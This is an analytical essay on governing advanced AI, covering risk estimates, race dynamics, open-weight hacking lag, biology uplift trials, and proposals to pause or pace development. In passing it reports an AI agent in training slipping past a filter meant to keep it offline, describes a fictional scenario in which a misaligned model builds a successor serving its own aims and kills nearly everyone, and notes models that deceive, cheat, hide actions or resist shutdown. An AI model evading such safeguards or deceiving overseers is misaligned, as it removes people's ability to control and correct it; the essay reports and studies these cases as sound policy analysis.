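A government can justify some precautions even at the lowest estimate in the table. A 0.38% chance of losing 8.3 billion people amounts to about 32 million expected deaths. A measure that cut the risk by a hundredth would save about 315,000 lives on average. If it cost $10 billion, that would be about $32,000 per life saved, and American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. The weak point in this calculation is the assumed reduction, which is also a guess, and some precautions could increase the risk.

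The disagreement matters much more for measures that require major sacrifices. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, while Irving wants a pause now. Two people who care equally about human survival could easily reach those opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 0.4% and the other at 50%.

Vermeer recommends steps that would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and more research on AI safety. Most of these would make it harder for either an AI or a person to cause extinction.

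Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans. Axios cites this year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause a loss of control. Axios also lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. A government could set a test for each ability and agree beforehand how to respond if a model passed.

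The Sienickis suggest measuring how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then stop it. If developers detected 90% of dangerous incidents in time and stopped 80% of those, they would fail to stop 28% of all dangerous incidents. Test exercises and real incidents could provide such figures, although results from today's models might not hold for much more capable ones.

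## Why protection against one danger can increase the other

When Anthropic found that Mythos could break into computer systems on its own, it could have kept the model to itself or published its weights. Keeping it would have denied it to criminals but left one company with an exceptional hacking tool. Publishing the weights would have ended that company's advantage, but criminals could have used the model too, and nobody could have recalled the copies. Anthropic chose a compromise and gave selected firms access through Project Glasswing.

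Most proposals for governing powerful AI involve a tradeoff between preventing misuse and preventing control by a small group. Limiting the technology to a few people means that fewer people can misuse it and fewer competitors race each other, but it also makes it easier for a small group to dominate everyone else. Wide access makes that harder, but misuse becomes more likely and harder to reverse.

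### Three holders or ten thousand

Suppose each of *n* holders of a dangerous AI has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it, and that these chances are independent. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If three governments each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the combined chance is about 0.3% a year. If 10,000 vetted companies each have a 0.001% chance, the combined chance is about 9.5% a year, even though each company is 100 times as safe as a government. Over ten years, the combined chance rises to about 3% for the governments and 63% for the companies. Each company would have to be over 3,000 times as safe as a government for the two groups to carry the same risk.

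The formula leaves out defence. If *p* is the chance that a company attempts something catastrophic, and defenders stop 97% of attempts, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 9.5% to about 0.3%. Spreading the AI might even improve defence, since hospitals and banks would have it as well as criminals.

The holders may not be independent either. If all 10,000 companies run copies of one model with the same hidden fault, they could all fail on the same day. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, the yearly chance of any failure is 0.001%, but a failure involves all 10,000 systems. Dependence can also raise the risk, for example if one attack inspires others.

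*p* also depends on the number of holders. A government with the only copy might be far more tempted to use it against everyone else than a government with two equally well-equipped rivals. The number of holders can also grow suddenly, without anyone's permission, if someone steals a copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has already infiltrated them.

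### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Letting many people have a technology is most dangerous if it makes mass destruction easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass, and people would have used the method to destroy many cities. Nobody knew in advance that real bombs would need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

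Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes or solve problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis isn't mainly about extinction. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

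Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. He guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Depending on how destructive the technology was, devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one such person to many thousands, so halving the number would help only in the narrow range where 8,000 people would be enough and 4,000 would not.

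Bostrom's general remedy is far more effective policing and global government. In one illustration, everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. But they are half of the problem here, because whoever ran such a system would be well equipped to rule permanently.

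Better alignment research wouldn't remove the conflict, because an obedient AI can still serve a dictator or a doomsday cult. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this point in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to cause a catastrophe, and expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery. He admits that his belief in such recipes comes partly from a physicist's intuition that many economists don't share.

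### How long secrecy lasts

Keeping a model's weights secret delays the spread of its abilities only until somebody publishes an equally good model. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but complied when AISI asked again.

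*Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October. On general ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. These findings don't clearly show that open models are catching up.

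The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that four months amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leading models improved twice as fast, open models four months behind would trail by 16 points.

The measurements are disputed. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. The newsletter Interconnects objects that the usual tests run models in simpler software than they are trained to use.

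AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag of four to seven months had held, open models would have matched it between August and November. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have since tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at hacking.

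A model can do harm even if it is less capable than frontier models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Secrecy gives defenders a few months' head start, which helps only if they use it to repair their systems.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

It is harder to test whether AI would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The best evidence is a randomised trial with a harmless virus, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models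 of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and generally got further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

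This result is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025. It also shows that a model's score on written tests is a poor guide to how much it helps people in practice, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were already beating PhD-level experts on some biology questions. But so few people finished the tasks that Hong and colleagues' trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

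We can't tell from this trial or the measured lag what later models will make possible. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are improving, and laboratory automation could replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked. A modest effect could also matter if many people had access. If AI made each of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example 1.4 times as dangerous, the total yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to about 13%.

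### Why a race makes developers less careful

Limiting the number of developers might also reduce racing. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or hurry. The winner gets 10, and the loser gets 4 because it can still use the technology later. A developer that hurries always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner hurried, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the average result for A, then for B.

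| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 7, 7 | 3.2, 8 |
| **A hurries** | 8, 3.2 | 5.6, 5.6 |

A and B each get more by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and get 5.6 each, although they would get 7 each if both were careful.

A greater danger makes cooperation easier. If hurrying brings a 40% chance of disaster, a developer that hurries against a careful rival gets only 6, so two careful developers have no reason to start hurrying. But if A expects B to hurry, A still does better by hurrying too, getting 4.2 instead of 2.4. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two countries. When the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

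Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger. If their estimates differ, the less worried country determines how fast both go. For example, if country A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and country B puts it at 40%, A hurries whatever B does, and B then hurries because A will.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the idea to any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus its safety level is highest wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

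Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

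The next table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These show the main results but aren't forecasts. More teams and more enmity increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does more information, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that doesn't need to cut safety to win.

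The result about information is awkward for people who, like Kokotajlo, want developers to publish more about their progress. But the model does not include agreements, which depend on each side knowing what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### Whether a responsible developer must stay ahead

AI companies often argue that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. The model partly supports this. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. With *e* = 1, shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.6 to 0.1. And if a careful company dropped out, the careless ones would still be racing.

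But the company has to use its lead for safety work, and its progress mustn't speed everyone else up. Suppose it gains three months on its rivals, but its success attracts so much investment to the whole industry that dangerous AI arrives a year sooner. The company can use the three months to test its models, but everyone else has a year less to prepare. Its rivals may also catch up by stealing its weights or training on its models' answers.

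Every developer can believe it is the responsible one. A team that thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster has a high *e*. In the table, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 for two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Teams that try to stay ahead for the sake of safety can therefore create a dangerous race because they sincerely distrust each other.

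The argument is most convincing when rivals would advance just as fast without the company, and when the company says beforehand how it will use its lead. Even then, a lead long enough for careful testing might also be long enough for the company to gain power over everyone else.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how one decision can lead to either danger. By autumn 2027, an American company called OpenBrain has automated most of its AI research, and a Chinese competitor is only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A small committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

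In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The government comes to rely on the successor and lets it build a robot economy. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can follow. The government gives OpenBrain much of the computing power of its American rivals to keep it ahead in the meantime. Humanity survives, but a small committee now directs a superintelligence that nobody else can resist.

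The scenario gives a concrete example of the conflict, though it can't show how likely either ending is. The committee can be careful only because the government has removed OpenBrain's domestic competitors, but those companies might also have restrained it.

Kokotajlo doesn't recommend the slowdown ending and has called it a "terrifying path". He told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their few best models, about ten artificial minds would decide almost everything, and somebody would have to choose their values. He hopes that early regulation and coordination could instead lead to a "distributed takeoff", with millions of AI projects rather than a couple of giant ones. That would make control by a few people much less likely, but with so many projects, even a small risk from each would add up.

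By September 2025 he had also moved his median forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029, partly because METR had found that AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down. METR's November study of Anthropic suggests the opposite, though it measured the progress of a whole company.

### One central project

Some people would go further than the slowdown ending and put all frontier development into one project from the start. A single project would have nobody to race, so it could stop if a test went badly. It would have only one set of weights to protect from theft, and inspectors would need to watch only one organisation. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they don't consider who would control the result.

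Merging companies within each country may reduce the risk of disaster less than it seems to. Suppose five companies, with enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of their own or each other's capability, become two national projects. If enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster in the model falls from 60% to zero. If the two governments fear each other more than the companies did and enmity rises to 1, the chance falls only to 50%.

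A central project would also make a hidden loyalty or an honest mistake more dangerous, because no independent developer could find it or offer an alternative. The case for centralisation is therefore much stronger if several countries or institutions share command. A project commanded by one president or chief executive would reduce the risk of a careless race but create the conditions for a coup.

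### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand AI misuse than try to restrict who has the technology. They argue that restrictions concentrate power, leave society dependent on a few systems that could fail, and are hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think defenders can often do more than the developer to stop misuse. For example, a developer can't tell from a request for a persuasive email whether it is for a legitimate business or a scammer, but an email provider can see that the sender is writing to a million strangers.

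The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

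Both could be right about different targets. A large software company can repair a flaw within hours, while a hospital may run old equipment for years. The attacks on Firefox worked because the fixes were already public but hadn't reached users, so faster updates would have helped more than better AI. Diseases are harder to defend against, since making and distributing a vaccine takes months. Bostrom points out that some technologies may have no adequate defence.

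Resilience has an important advantage over the other approaches because it protects people without giving anyone new power over others. Cleaner indoor air or quicker software updates would help whether the attacker was a lone criminal, a government or an escaped AI. Such measures also make it safer to spread AI widely, which makes control by a few people less likely. This is a good reason to try resilience first, but resilience isn't enough against abilities that could do irreparable damage the first time someone used them.

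### Separating access, ownership and authority

The conflict is less severe if one group can use an AI while another owns it and a third decides on its safeguards. Bostrom suggests a similar separation for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Scientists would still get their DNA, but the companies could refuse dangerous requests.

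Closed AI models already work in roughly this way. The developer can monitor users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options. But keeping the model closed leaves those powers solely with the developer, or with a government that can give it orders.

A law could separate ownership of a model from the right to use it and the power to remove its safeguards. For example, a company could own a hacking model and earn money from it, while thousands of hospitals, banks and software maintainers had a legal right to use it for defence. Removing the model's safeguards could require the consent of any two of three bodies (the company, a regulator and a panel appointed by the courts). If each body had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 0.7%.

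Stopping the model should be easier than unlocking it, but not so easy that one body could cut off its opponents. Any one of the three bodies might be allowed to suspend it for three days, but two would have to agree to a longer suspension. Under that rule, the Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic in June, which lasted 18 days, would have ended after three unless another body had supported it.

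The calculation fails if one politician appoints both the regulator and the judges, or if the company can ignore them because the weights are on its own servers. Hardware that required two separate keys might help with the second problem, though a government could still seize the servers by force.

None of this works once a model's weights are public. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for hacking risks but apparently doesn't cover open ones. Reviewers would have to examine an open-weight model before its release, and its developer could delay publication until defenders had repaired the flaws the model can find. The delay would help only until another developer published a similar model.

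## Slowing or stopping development until conditions are met

Delaying the release of one model gives defenders a few months to repair their systems. Many people who worry about advanced AI also want to delay building it, so that researchers have time to make it safe and the public has time to decide who should control it. Their proposals differ in what they would stop and how the delay would end, though news reports often call them all a "pause".

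### Four kinds of restraint

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. ITPro covered the appeal in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

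Aguirre wants a standing limit on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the compute that developers may use to train and run AI, and enforce the cap partly through security features built into the chips. Anyone who built AI with all three traits would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. He would let humanity as a whole lift the limit once the necessary science and institutions exist.

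Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

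| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | A deliberate decision by humanity as a whole |
| Amodei | Use of each new frontier model to build its successor | The end of the waiting period, unless an agency extends it |

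The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. It doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People could sign it whether they wanted to stop development immediately or hoped never to stop. The signatories disagree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

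A ban on superintelligence is hard to put into practice because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. The obvious substitute is a cap on training compute, which regulators can measure in advance. But a fixed cap would allow more capable models as methods improve. If developers learn to do the same training with half the compute each year, then after three years the cap would allow models that would have needed eight times as much compute when it began. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities steady.

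### What the time is for

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compares studying alignment in those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

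The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work the co-founder has in mind for the extra time, including longer testing, more careful operations and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions that others could use the time to improve security around biological laboratories, which would help even without progress on alignment.

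A waiting period after each new model adds little delay while development is slow but prevents the worst case, a runaway loop. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Without a wait, the developer could in theory complete any number of generations within 240 days. A 14-day wait after each model would limit it to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

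The rule doesn't limit how much better each new model can be than the last. Its effect also depends on what counts as a new model. A developer that improved its system a little every day might never trigger the wait, unless the law also counted accumulated changes.

### How anyone would know when to resume

Engineers in other dangerous industries write *safety cases*, documents that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre's book *Keep the Future Human* would require something similar. Its chapter "Engineering the future" says a guarantee should include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

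Testing alone can rarely supply such a number. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, the model would need about three million clean trials, all representative of real use. Even that result is unreliable if the model can tell when it is being tested. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof instead, for example that people can always shut a system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but a large neural network is far more complex.

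Outside evaluators can at least check whether a company is doing what it promised. Amodei wants them to work inside each developer with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do inside banks. They would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic has begun this, and OpenAI has promised to. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who confirms that a company did six weeks of safety work still can't say whether that was enough.

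Scientific consensus would be a broader test, but the October statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how much is needed. Experts can also agree on a principle and disagree about particular cases. In a survey of 51 experts cited by *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but they might have given very different answers about which capabilities those were. A few dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely if the consensus had to be nearly unanimous, while if a simple majority of AI researchers were enough, people whose salaries depend on AI companies might decide whether to lift it.

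Public consent is a separate condition from safety, since a technology can be safe and still unwanted. The blog reallyducksoup (2025) reports that in the organisers' own polling 64% agreed with the statement, while 5% supported the status quo. The margin is large, but people often change their minds once they see a policy's drawbacks. A poll also can't authorise development, and a legislature could do so only for its own country, although superintelligence would affect people everywhere.

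These tests work best together. Evaluators can establish the facts, a safety case can set out what they imply, independent scientists can challenge its reasoning, and elected bodies can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has yet specified which results at each stage would allow development to resume.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have paused

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, reports that for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

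In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. By late October it had also decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Freedom Bunker adds that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic may extend it, and that the company has held back general release of new frontier models until it gets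 better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor any proof of the delay. It also points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. These objections are fair, although embedded evaluators could check both if Anthropic let them report what they found.

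The same blog gives some evidence that the delay is real. In October, about a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had delayed a training run for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If a company falsely claims to have paused, its investors may therefore have a better legal remedy than the people the pause is supposed to protect.

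### The Accord, and what the law can enforce

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors to whom they all report.

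The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Still, directors who receive a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned.

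The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The next sign of whether the administration intends to do so may be a report on AI's risks and opportunities from its new Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days from early October, so the report is due in early February.

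Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't make them hire an auditor. The state can fine a developer that breaks its published promises. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy, and he suspects any company could easily game a mandatory report.

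The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and those that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators in most cases. Since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the European market. These powers are much more useful against a product on sale than against a model an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

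Amodei's proposed American law would cover some of this gap. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as the speed limit. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be sued for negligence. But Congress would have to pass the law, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

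Even the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws don't think their laws are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, each year of delaying it would let about 0.73% of the people now alive die. A year's delay would therefore save more of their lives than it loses only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points.

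The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If *p* is the risk of extinction that remains after the delay, the required cut is 0.73 × (1 − *p*) percentage points, or about 0.58 points when *p* is 20%.

The best length of delay then depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The next table shows how many years of delay would be worthwhile if each year removed a fixed share of the remaining risk and the death rate stayed constant.

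| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 11 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years |

So a person who expects rapid progress should want a shorter pause than someone who expects moderate progress, because the work is finished sooner. If progress is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves, even at a 20% risk. Anyone who agrees with the median superforecaster that the risk by 2100 is 0.38% can't justify even a one-year pause this way, since removing the entire risk would still fall short of 0.73 points. Amodei expects a year or two to make a great difference. If a two-year pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save about seven times as many lives as it lost. But no one has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk.

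The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths is optimistic. If it prevented only half of them, the threshold would halve. Less powerful AI might also prevent some of these deaths during the delay, which would further reduce the number caused by waiting. Keep the Future Human argues that medical researchers with good AI tools could achieve much of what people hope for from superintelligence, though it accepts that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost".

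Slow clinical trials are a less convincing reason to discount the harm of delaying superintelligence. If every cure takes ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrives, a year's delay still postpones every cure by a year. The delay wouldn't postpone a cure only if the bottleneck would last until the same date either way.

Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the threshold. Suppose superintelligence cured diseases but did nothing about ageing. The people who die in a given year are mostly old and might gain 15 years each, whereas extinction would take perhaps 45 years from the average living person. The threshold would then be about 0.24 points.

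Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If superintelligence ended ageing and people kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average, whereas the average person today has perhaps 40 years left. Judged only by expected years of life, building it would then be better than never building it, even with a 97% chance of extinction.

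The 97% comes from comparing surgery now with no surgery ever, so it is a weaker argument against a pause than it seems. A patient who needs surgery may still wait a month for a better surgeon. Bostrom himself concludes, under many of the assumptions he tries, that it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

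Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. If future people also count, extinction is a much greater loss and the case for waiting is stronger. With ten future people for each person now alive, the threshold falls below 0.07 points. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create someone is a loss, but people can care whether their grandchildren will have children without settling that question.

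Other dangers raise the threshold. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would have removed it, a delay must also reduce the risk from AI by enough to offset that. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the risk of permanent misrule. A pause that let one government continue development in secret might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of dictatorship.

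Keep the Future Human argues that if people wait until AI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This is true for a short wait, since more than 99% of people survive any given year. But over 30 years, roughly a quarter of the people alive today would die. The argument therefore supports a delay of a few years much better than an indefinite ban.

### Stockpiled compute

A pause on training wouldn't necessarily stop developers from buying chips. Suppose their compute doubles every six months, and a law forbids larger training runs for a year. When the law expires, each developer can train a model with four times as much compute as its last one, and skip the model it would have trained with twice as much, in which people might have noticed a fault.

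This objection is strong against a pause of fixed length, because everyone knows when it will end and can prepare. It is weaker against Aguirre's caps, since owning more chips doesn't permit a larger training run, and against a waiting period, which keeps the intermediate steps. Developers would also buy fewer chips if they expected to wait a long time before using them. New training methods are harder to deal with, because researchers could keep discovering them with small models and apply them all at once when the pause ended.

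### Commercial pressure

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches counters that Anthropic's products still came out on schedule and that its shares rose about 7% the day Amodei's essay appeared, though an index was adding the stock that day. Both can be right, because a delay in pretraining affects next year's products.

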